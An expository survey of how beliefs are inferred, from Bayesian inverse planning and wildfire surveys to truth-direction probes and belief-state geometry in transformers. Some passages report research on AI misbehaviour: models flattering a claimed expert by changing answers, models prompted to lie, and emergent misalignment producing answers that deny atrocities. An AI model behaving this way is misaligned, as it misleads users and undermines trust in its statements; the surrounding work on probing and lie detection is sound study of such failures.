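The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The goal is g, the initial layout of the maze is s₀, and the actions are a₁ to a_T. P(g) and P(s₀) are priors, the probabilities before anyone has moved. The remaining factors assume that the player usually takes efficient routes:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−βQ(a)) / Σ exp(−βQ(a′))

Q(a) is the cost of the best plan that begins with action a, the sum covers all available actions, and β sets how reliably the player picks the action with the lowest Q. If the two available moves have Q values of 5 and 7, and β is 1, the player chooses the first with probability 0.88.

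In the two-door example, suppose that all four combinations of belief and desire have a prior of 0.25, and that people choose the door that suits their belief and desire 90% of the time. After a left turn, Ann's combination and Ben's each rise to 0.45 and the other two fall to 0.05, so the probability that the person wants the apple is still 0.5. Naming the variables makes the ambiguity explicit but doesn't remove it. If the person has probably looked behind the doors, so that the prior for believing the apple is on the left is 0.95, the same left turn raises the probability of wanting the apple to 0.86.

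Ying and colleagues compared their model's ratings of a player's goals and beliefs with those of 100 people, who watched the player solve puzzles with some keys hidden in boxes. In one puzzle, only the circular gem required a red key, and reaching it also required a blue key. The player picked up a red key and then walked past box 1, so people's ratings and the model's both indicated that the player didn't believe there was a blue key in box 1. Across 18 puzzles, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. The ratings of a simpler model, based on the assumption that players always move physically closer to their gem, correlated with people's at 0.17 for goals and no more than 0.19 for beliefs.

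The priors also affected the correlation for beliefs, which was 0.92 when each statement about the player started with an even chance of being true, but 0.86 when each possible arrangement of keys started out equally likely. The model assumed that the player knew where every key was, which rules out false beliefs. These figures measure agreement with human observers, whose guesses about the player may be wrong in the same way as the model's.

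### Vectors labelled belief, desire and intention

Inverse planning requires someone to list the goals, possible layouts and rules of action by hand, which is hard outside a puzzle. Learned systems avoid this work. Many borrow their structure from belief-desire-intention agents, a type of software that draws on Bratman's account of planning.

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, list 17 works that represent intentions with machine learning: ten use vectors, five use text and two use probabilities. In ToMnet, the vectors represent the intentions of an agent that the system observes, while another listed system from 2018 generates the acting agent's own intentions. Agiollo and Omicini object that when intentions exist only implicitly in a network's vectors, nobody can check what the agent has committed itself to.

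Labelling the vectors doesn't solve this. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) describe a network with three layers of learned variables, which they call belief, desire and intention. They simulated 100 pedestrians, each making 1,000 trips across a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations, and had the network predict each destination from part of the route. They measured the error with the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). After a quarter of the route, HiVAE scored 0.104, ToMnet 0.858 and a Bayesian model 0.956. After 95%, they scored 0.102, 0.718 and 0.420 respectively.

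HiVAE's score hardly changed, which is odd because the first steps of a walk are usually compatible with many destinations. The comparison is difficult to interpret without an explanation. In any case, training rewards only prediction, reconstruction and a regular arrangement of the variables. Doering and colleagues call the first layer "belief", but they acknowledge that none of the three layers has an explicit connection to actual mental states.

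The same group's structured model, BDIBottleneck, does train its vectors to match known beliefs and desires. The simulated pedestrians choose among 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend class. Each pedestrian has a fixed set of preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five destinations are closed. The network estimates the preferences from ten past trips. It estimates the beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones, since a pedestrian who stops visiting a favourite place may think it has closed. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and a summary of the current route.

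Given the first half of a route, BDIBottleneck predicted the correct destination 36% of the time, compared with 35% for a Bayesian model that used the simulator's rule that pedestrians take near-shortest routes. Given the whole route, the Bayesian model scored 93% and BDIBottleneck scored 56%. When the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs absent from training, BDIBottleneck scored 52% on complete routes, compared with 44% for a network that was trained on the same labels but could bypass the two estimates.

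Because the estimates are separate, Doering and colleagues could edit one without changing the other. Halfway along a pedestrian's route, they replaced the estimated preferences with a preference for one type of destination, which raised the predicted probability of such places by 34 percentage points. Marking the actual destination as closed in the belief estimate lowered its probability by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for unfamiliar pedestrians. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first edit replaces all the preferences and the second mainly changes one belief out of 24. Still, removing the belief estimate changed accuracy by less than one point, so the network seems to have made little use of it.

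A harder test is whether the network's predictions after an edit match what the pedestrian would do. The researchers gave the simulated pedestrian the edited belief or preference and let it choose a destination again. The network's top prediction matched the new destination 6% to 22% of the time, and its top five included it 33% to 47% of the time. Random guessing would achieve about 4% for the top prediction and 21% for the top five.

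The simulator also makes beliefs easier to identify than they would be in real life. Its pedestrians' preferences never change, so if one suddenly stops going to a favourite café, a change in preference can't be the reason.

### Beliefs during a wildfire

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, tried to infer real people's beliefs from their decisions, using surveys of residents who lived through the Kincade fire in California or the Marshall fire in Colorado. Their model follows each resident through three events: a warning from officials, a warning from someone they know, and the sight or feel of fire nearby. At each event, it estimates six beliefs, such as "My home would be damaged or destroyed by fire" and "I might die", and predicts whether the resident will carry on as before, look for information, prepare or evacuate.

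The beliefs influence each other through an energy, a number that is lower when they fit together. Reversing the sign that Chen and colleagues use, the energy of a combination b is

E(b) = −Σ log φ_i(b_i) − Σ log φ_ij(b_i, b_j)

and its probability is proportional to exp(−E). Each φ_i measures the support for one belief, and each φ_ij measures how well two beliefs go together. Suppose there are only two beliefs, that the fire will damage the resident's home and that it will damage the neighbourhood. If every φ is 1, all four combinations have an energy of 0 and a probability of 0.25. If φ_ij is 3 for holding both beliefs, the energy of that combination falls to −1.10 and its probability rises to 0.5. The probability that the resident fears for their home rises from 0.5 to 0.67, with no new evidence about the home itself. Six beliefs have 64 combinations, few enough for the model to calculate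 them all.

The values of φ come from Qwen-8B, a language model with fixed weights. The researchers prompt it with the latest event and ask whether the resident is likely to hold each belief, once assuming they held it before and once assuming they didn't. Small trained components convert the resulting activations into values of φ, and others predict the action from the beliefs. Training increases the probability that the model assigns to the residents' actual actions, while keeping the beliefs it predicts from events alone close to those it infers from the events and the action together.

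Residents had rated the same six beliefs from 1 to 5, but the researchers used these ratings only to check the model's estimates. For most beliefs, the estimates correlated better with the ratings than those of three other methods, including AutoToM, a 2025 system that has a language model propose possible beliefs and then applies inverse planning. The new model was also the best at recovering which beliefs tended to rise together. It did less well on residents' fears of their own injury or death, which most people had rated low. Removing the interactions between beliefs, or the links between one event and the next, made the model worse at recovering the overall pattern but made little difference to its estimates of single beliefs.

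Ann and Ben's problem also arises here. A resident's actions don't determine whether a high value of the first variable means that their home is in danger or that it is safe, because the part that predicts actions would work equally well with its weights reversed. Chen and colleagues prevent this by using the two versions of the prompt as reference points. A belief gains support when the language model's activations are closer to those from the version in which the resident already held it than to those from the version in which they didn't. The meaning of each belief therefore comes from the prompt and from what the language model learned from text, while the residents' behaviour only adjusts the values. The ratings are a separate check, although residents gave them after the fire, when they already knew what they had decided to do.

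## Reading what a language model treats as true

Researchers with a copy of a language model can record its activations as well as its output. Output alone can mislead, because a model playing Aristotle will write that the Sun orbits the Earth, whatever it would otherwise treat as true. If the model's activations separate true statements from false ones, the direction that separates them describes the model's own state, not Aristotle's or the user's. Whether that state counts as a belief depends on further standards.

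### From activations to a direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, began with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran the statements through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the activation at the last token, the full stop, which is the only position with access to the whole statement. They then trained a separate probe on the activations from each of the model's 32 layers:

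p = σ(w · (h − m)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, m is the average activation over the training statements, and p is the probability that the statement is true. Gradient descent finds the weights w, which are the truth direction. If w is (2, −1) and h − m is (0.8, 0.2), the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 and p is 0.80.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

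A simpler method takes the average activation for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones:

d = m_true − m_false

Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced mass-mean probing in *The Geometry of Truth*. The method subtracts the average vector of false statements from the average vector of true ones to get a direction d, then scores a new statement by its position along d. They found that it identified truth directions better than other linear probes. This may be because a logistic probe can put a large weight on a tiny difference that happens to separate the training statements, while mass-mean probing gives a tiny difference little weight. For example, if the two averages are (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01), d is (2, 0.02).

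Both methods need labels, which is a problem if the aim is to find out what a model has learned that people don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, instead relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. They turned each question into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and the other with "No", and searched for a direction that gave the pair consistent probabilities. The error for one pair is

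(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give an error of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The second term prevents a probe from reaching an error of zero by answering 0.5 every time, which instead gives an error of 0.25.

Truth isn't the only property that reverses between the two texts. One of them always contains "Yes", so the method first subtracts each group's average to remove that difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cautions that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. If every question included a remark about what Alice thinks, she would agree with exactly one text in each pair, so a direction for her opinion could have as low an error as a direction for truth. The method also doesn't identify which end of its direction means true, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same error as 0.1 and 0.9.

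### Ruling out other explanations

With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the 1,116 statements that Poulis and colleagues used for training, even a random one. Only its score on new statements is informative, and even this can mislead if the probe has learned to work out the answer from other information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. For example, a researcher could assign each country at random to group 0 or group 1 and train the same probe to predict the group. If the probe is right 95% of the time about truth and 90% about the arbitrary groups, its success is better evidence of what the probe can learn than of what the model represents. This risk is also a reason to prefer linear probes, which are simple enough, according to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct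 Answers* (2026), to "read what a state encodes rather than learn the task themselves".

A probe can also learn to detect a statement's topic instead of its truth. If most of the true statements in a dataset concern Europe, a probe that detects Europe will do well on other statements from that dataset and badly on statements about chemistry. Researchers therefore hold out whole topics or sentence forms for testing. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion that was either valid or altered to make it invalid. They trained their probe on problems with 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a method based only on overlapping words.

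Neither check shows that the model uses the information, since a direction may be a by-product that no later layer reads. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations:

h′ = h + α(m_true − m_false)

If the model uses the direction, a positive α should make correct answers more probable. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length is a useful control, because any large addition may disturb the output.

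### How training could produce a truth direction

Researchers developed the idea of a truth direction between 2022 and 2024. Burns and colleagues found such directions without using labeled data, and Marks and Tegmark concluded from probes and interventions that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a line. These findings raised hopes of a general lie detector but did not explain why a network that only learns to predict text would separate truth from falsehood.

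Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that the separation helps with prediction because false statements tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. They found a modest version of this pattern in 2,913 news articles, where annotators had marked which events certainly did or didn't happen. Only 2.1% of the events certainly didn't happen, but two events from the same article both fell into this group about twice as often as chance would predict.

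They then built a toy version of the problem. Each training example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British. With probability ρ both attributes were correct. Otherwise both were random. Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and there are many possible attributes. A model that ignores the first pair should give the second correct attribute a probability of about 0.8. A model that checks the first pair can give it a probability near 1 after a correct pair and near 0 after an incorrect one. On average this reduces the prediction error by

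H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is 0.50 when ρ is 0.8. The benefit is largest at 0.5, where the first pair is most informative.

The toy network checks the first pair by comparing what it has memorised with what it receives. With all the learned strengths set to 1, it adds the following vector to its running total:

v = −(subject) + (subject that the attribute belongs to) + (memorised attribute) − (attribute received)

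For "France, Paris", v is −France + France + Paris − Paris, which is zero. For "France, Rome", it is −France + Italy + Paris − Rome. These four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so their sum has length 2. Suppose the prediction for the next attribute adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to v. The network then divides the total by its length, a step called normalisation. The prediction vector keeps its length after "France, Paris" but shrinks to 1/√5, or 0.45, after "France, Rome". Correct pairs therefore lead to more confident predictions, and the normalised activations for correct and incorrect pairs fall on opposite sides of a plane.

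Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on examples of which 99% were correct. It memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences went through the same two phases.

Llama-3-8B also behaved roughly as the theory predicts. After two false sentences, it gave the correct final word of the next sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower than after true ones. Adding three times the difference between the class means at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that Llama acquired it the same way as the toy network. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several possibilities.

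In the toy data, an attribute is "true" only because it usually follows its subject. If most texts repeated the same mistake about France, the network would learn to treat the mistake as true.

### Where truth directions fail

Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on plain facts and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on plain facts but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones, which means they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair.

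The reason is similar to the ambiguity between belief and desire in the two-door example. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. "Paris is in France" has t = 1 and n = 1, so t × n is 1. "Paris is not in Australia" has t = 1 and n = −1, so t × n is −1. The product records whether the city and the country belong together. In plain statements n is always 1, so t and t × n are equal, and a probe trained on those statements may learn either. At layer 7, a direction for the product explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, while a direction for truth itself explained 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction for truth was dominant.

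Even in later layers, the direction depended on the task. Directions for simple facts appeared in earlier layers than those for arithmetic. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, whereas a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts produced truth directions almost at right angles to the original ones. Adding an instruction sometimes helped, as probes trained on arithmetic with one generalised better to simple facts. The four models studied had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

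Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested how stable models' representations of truth are. They retrained probes for 21 models with an extra group of statements labelled true, then counted how many facts the new probe no longer classified as true. The extra statements were either from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", or invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The invented statements generally led the new probe to reject more facts. Retraining a probe leaves the model unchanged, so this test measures how the statements are arranged in the model's activations. In a second test, the researchers put 100 of the extra statements in the prompt and asked the models about facts. When the extra statements were invented, models often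 stopped accepting more than half of the facts they had previously accepted.

Conversation can also change a probe's reading. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes dialogues in which a truth probe's reading on Qwen2.5-7B moved with the answer the model kept. Servedio and colleagues (2025) caution that many truth probes were trained on artificial statements and may not work on text the model writes itself.

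Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that such failures don't rule out a general truth direction. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or by ethical standards. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others but did little better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model changed its answer to match the answer of a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. Yet a single probe trained on all these datasets worked well on every one.

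Neither failure clearly shows that the model fails to track truth. A model that changes its answer for someone with a doctorate in mathematics may be flattering them, but it may also be treating their opinion as evidence. In the second failure, the labels record whether the model met the user's expectations, not whether its statement was true.

To explain when probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions with a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how much activations vary:

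cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose that two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, which suggests that they classify statements differently. But if the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, weighting by Σ gives a similarity of (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09) = 0.83. The second coordinate hardly varies, so the difference in its weights rarely affects a classification. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Low ordinary cosine similarity between two truth directions, including the nearly perpendicular ones that Poulis and colleagues found, is therefore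 weak evidence that a model has separate notions of truth.

The researchers then trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this several times. The first five directions all worked across the datasets. After removing the directions that several kinds of truth shared, they found others that worked for one kind and were close to chance for the rest. They therefore proposed that truth directions range from general to specific.

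In steering tests with Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, the specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, but they suggest that the best direction for detecting falsehoods may not be the one the model uses to answer questions.

### Whether activations contain more than the answer

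Villuri and colleagues' small model answered "YES" to all 1,200 logic problems, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe could read the correct verdict from the model's activations, but most of the same information was already in its output scores. The margin is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". If the margin were usually about 9 for valid conclusions and 7 for invalid ones, the model would always answer "YES" because both numbers are above 0, but a threshold of 8 would separate them. The real margins had an AUROC of 0.89, and correcting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for this model and only 0.008 for a version with 8 billion parameters.

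Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, studied the same question in five models and reached the opposite conclusion. They used 50 questions to find the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers. For each new question, they then chose the answer whose activations lay farthest along that direction. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method chose correctly 59% of the time on a science test, compared with 46% for choosing the answer with the most probable text. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 80% and 29%.

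The comparison uses a weak baseline, however, because the prompt never showed the model all the options at once. Language models usually score much higher when the prompt lists the options and they answer with a letter. The direction from the science test also improved TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points. When the researchers used it to choose among model-written answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%.

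Other work from 2026 has mostly found that reading activations gives small gains over using the information in a model's output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60% of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output raised AUROC by less than 0.005 on one task and by 0.03 to 0.06 on another. *Revealing economic facts* (2025), however, found that a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text did, especially for less common statistics.

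Activations may reveal only a limited amount about whether an answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that they improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points at most. It points out that a refusal is the model's own decision, so the model's activations must contain information about it, whereas correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may have nothing inside it that marks the date as wrong.

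### When a model plays Darwin

In role-play, a model may write claims that it doesn't treat as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of 10 historical figures, such as Darwin, and 5 typical people of an era. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the person would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 that the person would have rejected, on matching topics. Both sets are false, so a difference in how a model treats them should reflect the persona.

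The researchers induced the personas by describing the character in the prompt, supplying up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, also trained the model to prefer responses in character and to describe itself as that person. For comparison, they trained other models on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. After this training, Llama-3.3-70B gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none.

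The truth probe learned from 800 true and 800 false statements in Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model and put all the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

Here s is the probe's raw score, and s_false and s_true are its average scores for known false and true statements. If those averages are −2 and 3, a claim whose raw score rises from −1 to −0.75 goes from 0.20 to 0.25 on the calibrated scale, a shift of +0.05.

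After persona fine-tuning of Llama-3.3-70B, that was the average shift for claims the persona would have accepted, even though the fine-tuned model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. The table compares the three kinds of training. The last two columns come from behavioural tests, in which the model first asserted a false claim. In one test, the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

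| Training | Shift towards true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison is inexact because the +0.28 shift concerns claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, and neutral falsehoods hardly shifted. We also can't tell from this shift how the model would treat the aether. Still, a character model trained with the same recipe and number of examples as the misaligned one changed less on both the probe and the behavioural tests, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

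The figure for Open Character Training is less reliable because it comes from layer 30. The researchers found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance around that depth when statements appeared in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked, claims that the persona would have accepted rose by 0.20 relative to those it would have rejected. The trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which is hard to explain as a fault in the probe.

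After persona fine-tuning, the model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. It defended 65% of claims that were true and accepted at the time, 14% of false claims the persona would have accepted, and 0.5% of false claims it would have rejected. The probe also weakly predicted which individual claims the model would defend. The model defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

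Together, these results are reasonable evidence that ordinary role-play changes what a model writes much more than what it treats as true. A separate probe for claims the persona would have accepted had a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe wasn't simply detecting what the character would say.

### Truth, plausibility and coherence

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Their results support this. After persona fine-tuning, the false claims that the persona would have accepted had an average calibrated score of 0.43. Training had raised that average by only 0.05, so it must have started at about 0.38, well above the average of 0 for ordinary false statements. The aether does not exist, but many books describe it as real, and a model has probably processed far more text supporting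 it than text that says Paris is in Peru.

Typical training sets make this confusion hard to avoid. "Paris is in France" is both truer and more common than "Paris is in Peru", so a probe trained on such statements can succeed by detecting either property. Ravfogel and colleagues designed their toy model so that the two are identical. Coherence raises a similar problem, because a statement can fit its context without being true. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a premise before a statement changed the probe's output for that statement. This change is appropriate if the probe is meant to measure what follows from the text, but not if it is meant to measure a fixed opinion about the world.

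Better test items can separate these explanations. Some of Villuri and colleagues' false conclusions used almost the same words as the true ones in a different order. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.90 on these, though there were only 73. In another test, the researchers described an ant moving around a grid and proposed a final position. Each false position was the correct endpoint of another route, so no position was more plausible than any other on its own. The probe scored 0.70 on routes of two or three moves, which it could not have done from plausibility alone, but only 0.58 on longer routes.

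## Uncertain beliefs as positions that move with evidence

A truth probe gives each statement a single score, but many beliefs divide a person's confidence among several possibilities. A belief state represents this division as a vector of probabilities that moves with each new observation.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a machine prints a 1 or a 0 at every step and has two hidden states, high and low. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in the high state and 0.3 in the low state. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who knows these rules but can't see the state starts with a probability of 0.5 for high. When a 1 appears, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that the state would print a 1, then divides by the total:

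0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The machine may then switch, which lowers the probability of high to 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68. A second 1 raises it to 0.85.

The order of the symbols matters as well as their counts, because older evidence is less informative about the current state. The observer's belief is 0.38 after a 1 followed by a 0, but 0.51 if the 0 comes first.

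With two hidden states, every belief state lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). With three, they fill a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), gives all three the same probability. The belief state (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) lies nearest the first corner. Mathematicians call this shape a simplex, and with four states it is a tetrahedron.

A matrix formula combines the observation and the possible switch:

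η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the current belief state and η′ the new one. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of printing symbol x and moving from each state to each other state. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, which makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For the symbol 1, the table has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27), so seeing a 1 changes the belief state from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.68, 0.32).

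### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a network that learns only to predict the next symbol ends up tracking a belief state. They trained a small transformer on strings of A, B and C from a process with three hidden states. The network received the symbols but never the states. For each input, the researchers calculated the correct belief state with the formula above, then fitted a linear map from the network's activation to the three probabilities:

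b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is an activation of 64 numbers, b is the belief state, and linear regression finds W and c.

The correct belief states for this process form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Each symbol squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner. The fractal therefore contains one distorted copy of itself for each possible latest symbol, each copy contains three smaller ones for the symbol before that, and so on. The linear map recovered this pattern from the activations.

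Since regression can find a pattern where there is none, the researchers ran several controls. The fractal sharpened gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture alone. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also reproduced it on the other 80%. Finally, they kept the fractal as the target but shuffled which belief state went with which input. The best map then sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

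Another of the processes shows why a network trained only to predict the next symbol has to learn so much about hidden states. This process prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a network that kept only its prediction for the next symbol would lose the first bit and be unable to predict the third.

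For this process, the distances between the belief states recovered by the map closely followed those between the correct ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had fitted the map to the correct belief states. It is more telling that a linear map could recover distinctions that make no difference to the next symbol, though only from the activations of all the layers together. The last layer only has to produce the next prediction, which doesn't depend on those distinctions.

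Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They showed that the activations contain the belief states, but did not test how the network updates them.

### Approximating Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule works through the symbols in order, with each belief state building on the last, whereas attention processes all the earlier positions at once. According to Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, attention gets around this by adding a separate correction for each symbol:

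r = π + Σ [P(current state | symbol at position s) − π]

Here π is the distribution before any evidence, and the sum covers all the symbols so far. Corrections from older symbols are smaller. In one of the trained transformers, attention to a symbol fell by about 45% with each step further back in the sequence.

This shortcut gives wrong probabilities for the two-state machine. There, π assigns the high state a probability of 0.5, a 1 at the current step adds 0.23, and a 1 at the previous step adds 0.18. After two 1s the total is 0.91, although the correct answer is 0.85. After three it is 1.05, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. The rest of the network has to correct such errors. In the transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, the activations just after attention formed a fractal of the wrong shape, and the next component turned it into one that closely matched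 the correct belief states.

More training brings a network closer to the correct belief states, but apparently only up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original study, and the error in the recovered belief states kept falling. In a single run of 100 million steps, the error later rose again and began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't represent the exact answer for this process, so it may end up with a close approximation.

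The size of the belief state is a more serious obstacle for natural language, which presumably depends on a huge number of hidden variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes at once, with each token combining the outputs of all five. Tracking the probability of every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking each process separately takes two numbers per process, or ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the network represented different processes in nearly perpendicular parts of the space.

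The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes separate tracking less accurate, because a surprising token may be noise that carries no information about the five processes. The networks still reduced their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, but with heavy noise they later used more. This tendency toward separate tracking could explain how a model fits many belief states into one residual stream, although the evidence so far comes from small networks and artificial data.

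### Hidden variables in ordinary text

Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English, so researchers can't calculate the correct belief state for a newspaper article. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary writing. Jerpelea used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to write 400,000 short documents, steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new model with 110 million parameters learned to predict this text from scratch.

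A linear probe on the new model explained 49% of the variation in the correct belief states. Its top prediction was the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. An ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities under each direction was right 76.2% of the time.

Most of this success came from recognising how each direction affects the text. Jerpelea trained a control model on documents in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions, so this model had no ring to learn. A probe on it still explained 41% of the variation on the original documents. The main model's extra eight points plausibly reflect what it had learned about which directions follow which. The two models did equally well before the first switch in a document, as expected under this explanation, because the ring provides no information at that stage.

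The main model also arranged the eight directions in a ring, with directions that have similar average activations close together. This ring is different from a belief state, which divides probability among the eight directions. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true order fitted the averages best, although the ring explained only 38% of the variation between them. Two concepts may therefore be close in activation space because one tends to follow the other in text, even if their meanings are unrelated.

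In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states that nobody had deliberately put there. The search looked for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. The shape alone is weak evidence, because unrelated features can also span a triangle if each is active in different texts. But if a position inside the triangle represents a mixture of possibilities, it should predict the next token better than any single feature does.

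Five of the 13 candidates passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples. The paper is inconsistent about whether one of three random control groups also passed. Only one of the five also had a good steering score. It seemed to separate writing about other people or things from first-person writing, and steering along it produced the intended kind of text 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the best control group. None of this establishes that the model tracks a belief state, because there was no correct distribution to compare against, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

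### When the source changes

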